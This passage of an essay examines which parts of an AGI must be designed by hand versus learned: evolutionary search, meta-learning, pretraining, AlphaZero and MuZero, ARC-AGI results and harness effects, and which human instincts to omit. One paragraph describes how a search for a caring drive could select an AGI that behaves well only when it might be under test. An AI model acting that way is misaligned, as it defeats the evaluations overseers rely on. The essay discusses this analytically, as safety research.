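A large part of the problem is the amount of computing required. If testing one candidate takes a computer one day, a search with 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations would take a million computer-days, or about 2,700 computer-years. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power gets more capability from training one big model than from dividing that power among millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs.

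The time a search needs to test each candidate depends on the part being designed. A candidate escape reflex can be tested in a few simulated seconds by checking whether the robot got away. A drive affects a system mainly through what the system learns, so testing a candidate drive means letting a system learn with it for a long time. A drive may take only a few lines of code to write and still be one of the parts that take the most computation to find by search.

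### Meta-learning

Meta-learning uses one learning process to improve another, often by gradient descent. In 2017 Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine used it to find starting weights, θ, that would allow a network to learn new tasks quickly. Their method minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Lᵢ is the network's error on task i, and the expression in brackets gives its weights after one step of learning on that task, with α setting the size of the step. The method therefore evaluates the starting weights by how well the network does after a little training, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues evaluated theirs before any training. A network with Finn's kind of starting weights might be useless at first and good after a few examples. It would still learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense, with a strong inductive bias that nobody wrote by hand.

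Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated design. He thinks automated search works best for things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and depend on fairly simple principles, such as that things are often composed of other things. He also pointed out that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and that meta-learning, as far as he knew, had either only adjusted settings within human designs or not produced leading results.

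That record changed when Oh and colleagues used meta-learning to find a learning rule that beat hand-designed ones. But people designed the agents that used the rule, and the games supplied the rewards. The result is therefore good evidence that a search can find an innate learning rule, but much weaker evidence that it can find the right drives.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Most developers of language models start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a huge amount of text before any more specialised training. In his 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He argued that a network with billions of weights needs a rich source of information to set them. Developers won't rerun evolution, but they can train the network on vast numbers of internet documents so that later training doesn't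 start from nothing. In an October 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy said that imitating human writing produces something closer to a ghost than an animal, although developers could make it more animal-like over time.

According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel questioned the comparison because evolution had to compress its results into DNA, which makes it seem closer to finding a learning algorithm than to storing knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the compression was miraculous and that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said the aim was to build something useful rather than an animal.

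Zador had drawn a similar distinction in 2019. Developers usually pass on most or all of a pretrained network's weights, while an animal inherits only what fits in its genome, and that limit may favour more general rules. But he also suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", because training an artificial network partly serves the role that evolution serves for animals.

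Byrnes thinks the comparison gets the brain's structure wrong. A pretrained network has one pathway, and later training modifies the knowledge it starts with. He believes brains have separate pathways for innate responses and for learning. Besides the two smell pathways in fruit flies, he cites a 2010 study that reported a similar division in *C. elegans*, though he is not sure the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch. He compares evolution to a search over wiring plans, learning settings and rewards. Choosing a network layout that suits images also has a large effect on what the network learns, but people don't usually call that pretraining.

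Further training can damage what a pretrained network has already learned, as it did when the transformer in the Monty tests learned objects one at a time. But a mouse that has learned to ignore a looming disc still has an intact escape circuit. Pretraining alone doesn't provide this protection, though developers could get it by freezing the pretrained network and adding a separate learner beside it.

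Pretraining could still be a good way to build a machine, even if Byrnes's objection is right. A system that starts with a good model of the world might need fewer innate aids to learning, such as curiosity. But Karpathy expects reinforcement learning to come after pretraining, and somebody has to supply the reward for it or a way of learning one.

### What a designer can inspect and change

All of these routes leave some work for people, and they differ in how easily people can correct the result.

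| Route | What people supply | What they can inspect and change afterwards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the part by hand | The part itself | Every line of code | Engineers' time |
| Evolutionary search | A test and a range of possible designs | The test and range, and sometimes the resulting design | Testing many candidates |
| Meta-learning | Tasks, a measure of success and an initial learner | Named settings, but a learned rule may be hard to read | Many runs of the inner learner |
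| Pretraining | Data and a training objective | The data, and behaviour through further training | Usually one very large run |

Readable code can still produce behaviour that is hard to predict. A reward for step count, for example, may take one line to write and still be easy to cheat, but an engineer who discovers the trick can at least find the line that caused it.

A drive that came from a search can be hard to correct, as caribou show. They time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Chen and Macosko report that climate change has disrupted the match between these two signals, yet the caribou still follow day length. If engineers had written the rule, they could find the reference to day length and replace it. If a search had spread the rule across thousands of weights, they might not know which signal it used until the two no longer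 matched.

Byrnes contrasts two ways people might build a brain-like AGI. In the first, a search produces the learning algorithm and the reward calculation together, as one tangled program that nobody understands. In the second, people design the learning algorithm and add their own rewards, starting with whatever is easy and obvious. He expects the second, partly because the tangled program would run much more slowly if neither the programmers nor their software tools could analyze how it worked. However, he says he has no idea which would make it easier to build a safe AGI.

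Engineers can also combine hand design with search. They could write a robot's escape routine and let a search tune one number, the routine's sensitivity to an approaching object. Evolution seems to have tuned escape in deer mice in much the same way. A search could also set the persistence of an action selector or the strength of a global signal. Premise 6 therefore overstates how much hand design these cases need, because engineers have to define each part clearly enough to test it but don't have to work out every detail.

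Drives are the hardest structure to find by search, because a search is only as good as the test it uses to select candidates. Engineers looking for a drive that makes an AGI care about people could let thousands of candidate AGIs grow up in simulation and keep those that treated people well. An AGI that cared about people would pass, but so would one that had learned to behave well whenever it might be under test. To tell them apart, the engineers would need a test that measured what each AGI wanted, and that test might be as hard to write as the drive itself.

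## What AI systems show about built-in knowledge and scale

Built-in knowledge is easier to test than a built-in drive, because engineers can leave a piece of knowledge out of a program, train the program, and check whether it still succeeds. The results matter because premises 1 to 5 leave nearly all knowledge of the world to the learning modules. If the modules can't learn about objects, space and number by themselves, the list of built-in parts is too short.

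Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers build in too little. He treats a mind as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. But *a* can't be zero. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so every learner has some inductive bias.

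### Marcus's ten candidates

Marcus debated LeCun at New York University in October 2017 and brought a list of ten things an AI might need from the start. Five concern the physical world: objects; places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time; the uses an object offers, such as gripping a handle; closeness in space and time; and cause and effect. Three concern the format of thought: structured representations like those of algebra, operations on variables, and the distinction between a type and one instance of it, such as cups in general and the cup on the desk. The last two are translational invariance, which lets a system recognise something wherever it appears, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Marcus later called leaving out time a glaring omission.

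The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list. By Marcus's account, LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate, and he didn't suggest any others. In a discussion with the linguist Christopher Manning at Stanford a few months later, LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil", because a learner needs some of it to get by on a realistic amount of data, but any built-in assumption will be wrong in some cases. So he wanted some innate machinery, but as little as possible. His best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in translational invariance, and Marcus quotes a 1989 paper in which LeCun wrote that a network generalises better as the amount of built-in knowledge increases.

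### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

Marcus used a series of game-playing programs as his test case. In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go "starting *tabula rasa*", without examples of human play. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, but their designers had built a good deal into them.

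One built-in part was Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for looking ahead. From the current position, the program tries a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on, and estimates who is winning at the end of the line. It repeats this hundreds of times, averages the estimates for each first move and spends more time on the moves that look best. The program has to determine what the board will look like after each move, so it needs the rules of Go, which DeepMind also supplied. The network itself was convolutional. It applied the same small filters at every point of the board, so a pattern learned in one corner could be recognized in the others. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure for reflecting and rotating positions, because the rules of Go treat all eight versions alike.

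| | Atari deep Q-network (2015) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for looking ahead | None | Built in | Built in | Learned |
| Tree search | None | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Convolution | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Board symmetries | None | Built in | None | None |
| Set of possible actions | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |

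Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go, that it failed, and that nobody published the failure. His inference that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra innate structure therefore rests on a guess, though a plausible one.

In one published comparison, more computation made up for a missing piece of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero did not use the board symmetries that had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as many training positions from each game, but it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

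### MuZero

In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind removed the rules from the search as well. Their program, MuZero, looks ahead with a model that it has learned, which consists of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what MuZero has observed so far into a list of numbers, s⁰, called a hidden state. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, aᵏ, and predicts the immediate reward, rᵏ, and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and predicts which actions are worth considering, pᵏ, and how well the game will turn out, vᵏ. MuZero can consider a move, a reply and a second move by applying g three times, without playing them in the real game.

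Training pushes the predicted reward toward the actual reward, the predicted value toward the eventual result, and the predicted actions toward those that came out best in the full search. The hidden state needs to contain only what helps with these three predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. So a program can learn the effects of the rules well enough to plan with them at a superhuman level. MuZero still had built-in tree search and convolution, and it was given a complete list of possible actions and a signal for winning. In board games, it also received the list of legal moves for the actual position. It got no such list for the positions it simulated during search, so the search could include illegal moves, but MuZero soon learned to ignore them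 because they never occurred in real games.

Tree search has proved harder to remove. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a large network to play chess without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But the network learned from positions evaluated by Stockfish, a chess program that uses search, so it still depended on search done before training.

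Marcus also objected that AlphaZero's skill was narrow. A person who plays Go can say whether the board is symmetrical, try to lose on purpose, play on a board of a different size, and learn the rules of a new game within minutes. AlphaZero could do none of this. The objection applies to MuZero too, because DeepMind also trained it separately for each game.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton drew a general conclusion from programs like these in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. His argument has roughly this form:

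1. The price of computation falls exponentially, so over a few decades researchers can use vastly more of it.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Knowledge that people write into a system helps at first, but it grows only as fast as people can add to it.
4. That knowledge also tends to complicate the system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
5. In the long run, therefore, general methods with little built-in knowledge win.

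Sutton's evidence is historical. Chess programs that searched deeply beat ones that encoded human understanding of chess, and the same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced the edge detectors that researchers had designed.

The fourth step is more important than it seems. Without it, an engineer could have both the built-in knowledge and the extra computation, and would have no reason to leave the knowledge out. The argument also covers only knowledge about the world. Sutton wants people to design the methods by which a system learns and searches, and the reinforcement learning he helped to found needs a source of reward, so accepting the bitter lesson doesn't require rejecting premise 5.

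Brooks, who had built his robots from hand-designed layers, published a reply within days called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human design had moved to other parts of the work, since people chose the layout of each network and collected and labelled the huge data sets. His main example was the convolutional network, the greatest success of deep learning at the time. People had designed its front end so that the network wouldn't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making it learn this would multiply the computation needed for training by orders of magnitude. He also complained about the energy these methods use and doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

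AlphaZero fits both Sutton's account and Brooks's. Its designers removed human games from the training data, as Sutton would recommend, but kept a search procedure that people had developed over many years. Brooks's claim about convolution was more specific, and other researchers tested it within two years.

### How much data replaces convolution

Convolution builds very strong assumptions into a network. A black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 numbers. If a network's first layer turns it into another grid of the same size, and every output has its own weight for every pixel, the layer has 50,176² weights, or about 2.5 billion. A convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter across the image has nine. By using it, the designer in effect assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

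In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of this built-in structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position codes, so the network had learned the two-dimensional layout of images from examples.

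The team trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a collection of 300 million labelled images. With 9 million images, the vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as much computation to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. After training on the whole collection, the largest transformer correctly identified 88.55% of pictures in ImageNet, the standard test, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and its training took about a quarter as much computation. Brooks's estimate of the cost was wrong in this case, at least for someone who already has the images. Monty's built-in coordinate system gave it an advantage over a transformer on a small amount of data, similar to the convolutional network's.

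The crossover between 9 and 90 million images depends on how the transformer is trained, though. A few months later, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone and got 81.8%, compared with 77.9% for a similar transformer in the original study. Much of the gain came from training on altered copies of each picture, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured ones. People choose those alterations because they know that a flipped dog is still a dog, so human knowledge came back in through the training data, much as Brooks would have expected. With a convolutional network as a teacher, the transformer reached 83.4%.

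In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and got 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, roughly level with vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. This is a problem for the fourth step of Sutton's argument, because the assumption built into convolution did no harm at the largest scale, even though there was enough data to make it unnecessary.

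### Core knowledge and the ARC puzzles

Recognising photographs doesn't test most of the items on Marcus's list. Chollet designed a better test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

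Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knew beforehand) and its experience. By this definition, a designer can raise a score without adding any intelligence, by writing in more knowledge or by training on more examples. To compare people and machines fairly, he restricted the puzzles to knowledge that he thought every human has from early in life:

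- **Objects** hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact.
- **Agents** are objects that pursue goals.
- **Number** covers counting, comparing and sorting small quantities.
- **Geometry** covers lines, symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside something.

Marcus took these from Spelke's research on what she calls core knowledge. In an email he quotes, Spelke counts at least six systems, counting navigation separately from recognising shapes, and social beings separately from agents. She doubts there are many more, because a baby with too many systems would need extra information to work out which one to use.

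An ARC score can show whether a machine has core knowledge, but not where that knowledge came from. A program with a hand-written object detector could get the same score as a network that learned about objects from a trillion words.

Hand-written knowledge did better at first on the ARC puzzles. The winner of the original ARC contest in 2020 wrote well over a hundred grid operations by hand and had a program search for combinations that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while the language model GPT-3 solved none. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reports in *Results* that OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 98.5% in September 2026, and 95.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. As far as the developers have disclosed, none of these language models has a hand-written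 module for objects or number.

These systems had an enormous amount of experience to learn from, and some of it may have resembled the test. The best entry in the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and someone had to decide what those puzzles should look like.

Much smaller networks provide a cleaner test, because they have not been trained on any text. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, gets about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built many assumptions into its architecture, including that a puzzle's rule usually still works if the colours are swapped or the grid is rotated. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer with fewer such assumptions, although its position codes encode the grid's layout. It trained from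 scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and got 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. If so, a network can learn a fair amount of "core" knowledge from a thousand examples, provided that somebody chose the examples to illustrate it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

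ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to the test that Marcus said AlphaZero would fail. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them.

The leading models at first scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing what the model retains. With that system and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who had completed them. Marcus's claim that people have a special ability to pick up new games no longer holds for games of this type.

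Some of what Astra did still seems to vindicate Marcus. It kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do in what order. One note listed a turn number, a position, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it was facing. The notes represented objects, locations and operations on variables, all of which are on Marcus's list. He appears to have been right that such representations are useful, but no engineer wrote this notation into Astra. The model presumably learned to build such representations from the code and mathematics that people have written.

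Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, which also tests goal-setting, doesn't count against premise 5. Astra worked out what each game required, but it tried to win because people had trained it to complete tasks and had given it the games as a task.

These games may not have been entirely new to the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but according to The Decoder, it improved far less over the previous Opus model on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. On another that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on data from that genre of game, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers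 behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

### What the structure around a model contributes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions, and determines what the model can still refer to on the next turn. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

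| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 come from ARC Prize. The other scores come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so they are less certain. The harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the other column.

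For Astra, memory mattered more than extra thinking. It scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none" and the provider adapter on. At its highest reasoning setting with the standard harness, it scored 62.7% and cost slightly more to run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

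The 37-point gap could be described as a gain from what engineers added to Astra or as a loss caused by the standard harness. OpenAI prefers the second description. As The Decoder explains, the official harness in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. ARC Prize answers that companies' models should face the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

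Either way, the structure that made the difference was general-purpose. A system for retaining reasoning contains no information about objects, number or agents, and would work just as well for writing a legal brief. Brooks was right that people would keep designing important parts, but the part they designed here was memory, which isn't on Marcus's list.

Other successful entries follow the same approach. Tufa Labs, whose system won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize says the team's harness converts each game's state into Python variables, so the model can treat the game as a programming problem. The same team won the contest in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a general tool, the ability to run code, and Astra used it to write its own special-purpose programs.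 For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and one for predicting patrols.

### Two readings of the 2026 systems

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks people may look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If he is right, the case for innate modules is much weaker, because Astra has no built-in module for objects or numbers and learns unfamiliar games faster than most people do.

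A nativist can reply that Astra had already been pretrained when it first played those games, and that pretraining had given it some of what evolution may have given us. I think this reply is correct, but it weakens the nativist's position considerably. A nativist who makes it concedes that nobody has to write core knowledge by hand, because a general learner can get it from data. The nativist is left with a claim about efficiency, that a learner with only a child's few years of experience would need a better start. The vision transformer suggests that this is true for some kinds of learner, since it performed worse than convolutional networks until it had tens of millions of training images.

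On this first reading, further progress should come from more computation, more data and more varied training. The gap between the two harnesses should narrow as models learn to keep better notes. OpenAI's score with the standard harness rose from 62.7% to 70.3% in under three months, which is slight evidence of this. Robots should become dexterous in the same way, without hand-built controllers.

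Byrnes and LeCun read the evidence differently, and hold that language models are not yet general intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes predicted that they would level off before becoming the kind of AGI he worries about, and that a more brain-like learning algorithm would overtake them. He thinks the important ability is to keep learning for years without human examples, as people did when they invented farming and science. LeCun has argued for years that a system can't learn enough about the physical world from text, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds models of that world. ARC Prize also declines to call Astra an AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

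Their view predicts that language models will keep doing well on closed tests and keep doing poorly in open-ended work, especially when a job takes months or involves physical objects. It also predicts that a different design that never stops updating its model of the world will eventually do better with much less data. That wouldn't show that Marcus's list is right either, because both men expect a system to learn about objects and space by itself, and the innate parts they want are mainly drives.

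ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says should appear in early 2027, may help to decide between the two readings. It will test whether systems can create new ideas, whereas earlier versions tested whether they could find a rule that someone else had made up. If language models quickly did well on it, that would be some evidence against Byrnes's view. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team already credits current systems with new results in mathematics, including OpenAI's claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow. People had already formulated those open problems, so solving them falls somewhere between following rules and inventing things.

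Robots provide the most direct evidence for now. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine language models took turns directing a simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. Grasping was the main problem, which fits LeCun's view. The balance controller is also the kind of special-purpose part that premise 2 calls for. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 overall, against 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

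The same article describes an experiment in which the company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it better control software, which let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes. The model hadn't changed, so all of the improvement came from the structure around it. But people hadn't built that structure entirely by hand, because Robocurve had developed the new tools with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

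## Which human instincts to leave out

Astra stood bottles upright with a robot arm without built-in hunger, jealousy or fear of spiders. Premise 7 is that a general intelligence could also do without most human instincts, though some may be worth including for moral reasons.

### Three classes of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that designers could build into an AGI into three classes. The first contains the drives a system needs to become generally intelligent. The second contains the other drives that evolution gave people. The third contains drives that no human or animal has, which programmers can create by writing a new reward.

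| Drive | Class | Will developers include it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Needed | Yes, at least early in training |
| Attention to human speech | Probably needed | Probably, and a simple speech detector would do |
| Hunger | Other human | No, though a robot may get a penalty for a low battery |
| Sympathy | Other human | No, because nobody knows how to write it |
| Raising a company's bank balance | Invented | Yes, because it is easy to write and looks profitable |
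| Doing what a supervisor wants | Invented | They would like to, but nobody knows how to write it |

On this account, an AGI will lack most human instincts unless somebody works out how they work and persuades developers to add them. The practical decision is therefore which instincts are worth that effort.

### People with unusual instincts

Byrnes counts social instincts among the optional drives, citing people whose social instincts are unusual. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and he says they understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. He argues that everyone would call a machine with the same abilities an AGI. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala, a brain structure important in fear.

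One highly intelligent person with no sympathy would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't require sympathy. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also supports this conclusion. It found a correlation of only about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, so one explains about half a percent of the variation in the other.

It is harder to find somebody with no social instincts at all. Byrnes thinks even sociopaths have some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. He supposes that everybody has the same circuits, set to different strengths, and that a drive can be weak enough to be effectively absent.

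Autism fits his argument less well. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he offers a guess he calls very speculative: stereotypical sociopaths have unusually low bodily arousal, while some people find another person's attention so overwhelming that they avoid it and become autistic. If he is right, some autistic people have an unusually strong social reaction rather than a missing one. Many autistic people also care deeply about other people's pain, even if they find faces hard to read.

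SM is the weakest example. Byrnes himself lists the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, so losing it need not remove any innate drive. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other people with the same damage to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. SM shows almost no fear of snakes or of people who threaten her, but all three panicked, which suggests that at least one innate fear response still worked.

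These people also grew up among others with more typical social instincts, who fed them, talked to them and taught them what earlier generations had discovered. They are therefore good evidence that an individual can be highly intelligent with very little sympathy or guilt, but they provide little evidence about whether a whole society without those instincts would have invented language or science. This limitation matters less for an AGI that learns from human records, because it can use what humans have already developed. It matters more for the sort of AGI that Byrnes expects, in which groups of machines develop new fields for years without human examples.

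### Drives that serve a body

Many instincts serve a body that a machine won't have. An AGI in a data centre has no use for hunger or a fear of venomous spiders. Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires a complete, working body. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), he cites Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed Irish poet and novelist who was quadriplegic all his life. If a bodily feature such as hormones turned out to matter, engineers could simulate it.

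Nolan could still see, hear and feel hungry, so his life shows only that a thinker can do without most movement. But the general argument is sound for drives like hunger, provided that engineers replace the ones whose purpose still applies to a machine, for example by using a penalty for low battery in place of hunger. The argument gives no reason to leave out sympathy, because sympathy evolved for living among other people and an AGI will have people around it too.

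Pain is more complicated, because a robot does have a body that it can damage. Rare genetic conditions leave some people unable to feel pain. They can have normal intelligence, but as children they often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. A robot needs something to keep it from damaging itself, and a force limit or a penalty for damage might be enough.

The objection to copying human pain is that the machine might suffer. Byrnes thinks AGIs with brain-like algorithms will be conscious whatever their drives are, even if their designers try to prevent it. If he is right, leaving out pain might reduce suffering but couldn't rule it out, since other penalties might also feel bad.

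Making every reward positive wouldn't settle whether a robot suffers. Suppose a robot that works without end receives −1 at every step while it is damaging its arm and 0 otherwise. With a discount of γ = 0.9, constant damage is worth −1/(1 − γ) = −10 and careful work is worth 0. If an engineer adds 1 to every reward, the values become 0 and 10. The difference is still 10, so the robot's preferences don't change. It would be odd if this edit turned a suffering machine into a contented one. Nobody knows which feature of a penalty, if any, makes it hurt, which is a reason to be cautious about copying the whole human pain system when a simpler signal would protect the robot equally well.

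### Whether the dangerous instincts come out cleanly

Jealousy, aggression and a hunger for status cause trouble in people, and they could do more harm in an AGI that can copy itself or work a thousand times faster than its rivals. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes would leave out rage, the lust for power, teenage rebellion and pleasure in an enemy's misfortune. The potential for harm is the most persuasive reason not to copy every human instinct, but leaving some out assumes that designers can remove the bad ones without damaging the good ones.

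Byrnes's own model makes that doubtful. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of reward. Which kind a person gets depends on whether the circuit is treating someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them in return.

| | The other is thinking about something else | The other is thinking about the person |
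|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy | Approval: it feels good when they are impressed |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

Byrnes suspects that two groups of cells, one for friends and one for enemies, inhibit each other. If so, an engineer could remove the enemy setting simply by omitting the second group. *Two paths forward* treats compassion and spite as separable, and suggests raising compassion beyond the human range. But Byrnes calls the situation a bit of a mess and expects side effects.

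His explanation of how people enforce norms suggests one such side effect. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and they both see Ella lie. If Carol gets angry with Ella, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol will enjoy Doris's approval. Carol's anger uses the enemy setting, so an AGI without that setting might never be cruel, but it might also have no wish to confront someone who lies.

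Status-seeking is even harder to remove. In Byrnes's model, the approval reward drives much of status-seeking and much of people's willingness to follow norms. People can get this reward even when alone, because imagining a friend's reaction gives a faint version of it, which he identifies with pride. If designers removed the reward to keep an AGI from craving admiration, they would also remove its pride in behaving well when alone.

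All of this depends on a circuit that nobody has found. The model may be wrong, and a brain with separate circuits for status and norm-following would be much easier to edit. Designers don't yet know which kind of brain they would be working with.

### The cost of copying instincts

Copying every instinct would be a huge project. The hypothalamus has hundreds of small groups of neurons, and Byrnes says the ones his model assigns to friends and enemies are probably among those nobody has studied. Progress is faster in mice. An Asterisk article describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. Even so, according to the article, testing Byrnes's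 theory properly would take brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

Accounts of human social drives are also changing quickly. Byrnes described the problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and extended his answer to it the following year. By June 2026 he had added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers not to bother with it because so little of it still seemed worthwhile. An engineer who had based an AGI's instincts on that essay would have built in the wrong ones.

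The effort required is a good argument against copying all the human instincts, but not against copying a few. Byrnes hopes that about 20% of the circuitry might account for 80% of people's social intuitions and behaviour. The drives an AGI needs would probably take even less work than that 20%. Researchers have published a lot on artificial curiosity, and existing tools can distinguish speech from other sounds. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher with a good enough learning algorithm might get the needed drives right in a couple of tries, though he is very unsure. Developers could therefore have a working AGI long before anybody understands sympathy well enough to build it in.

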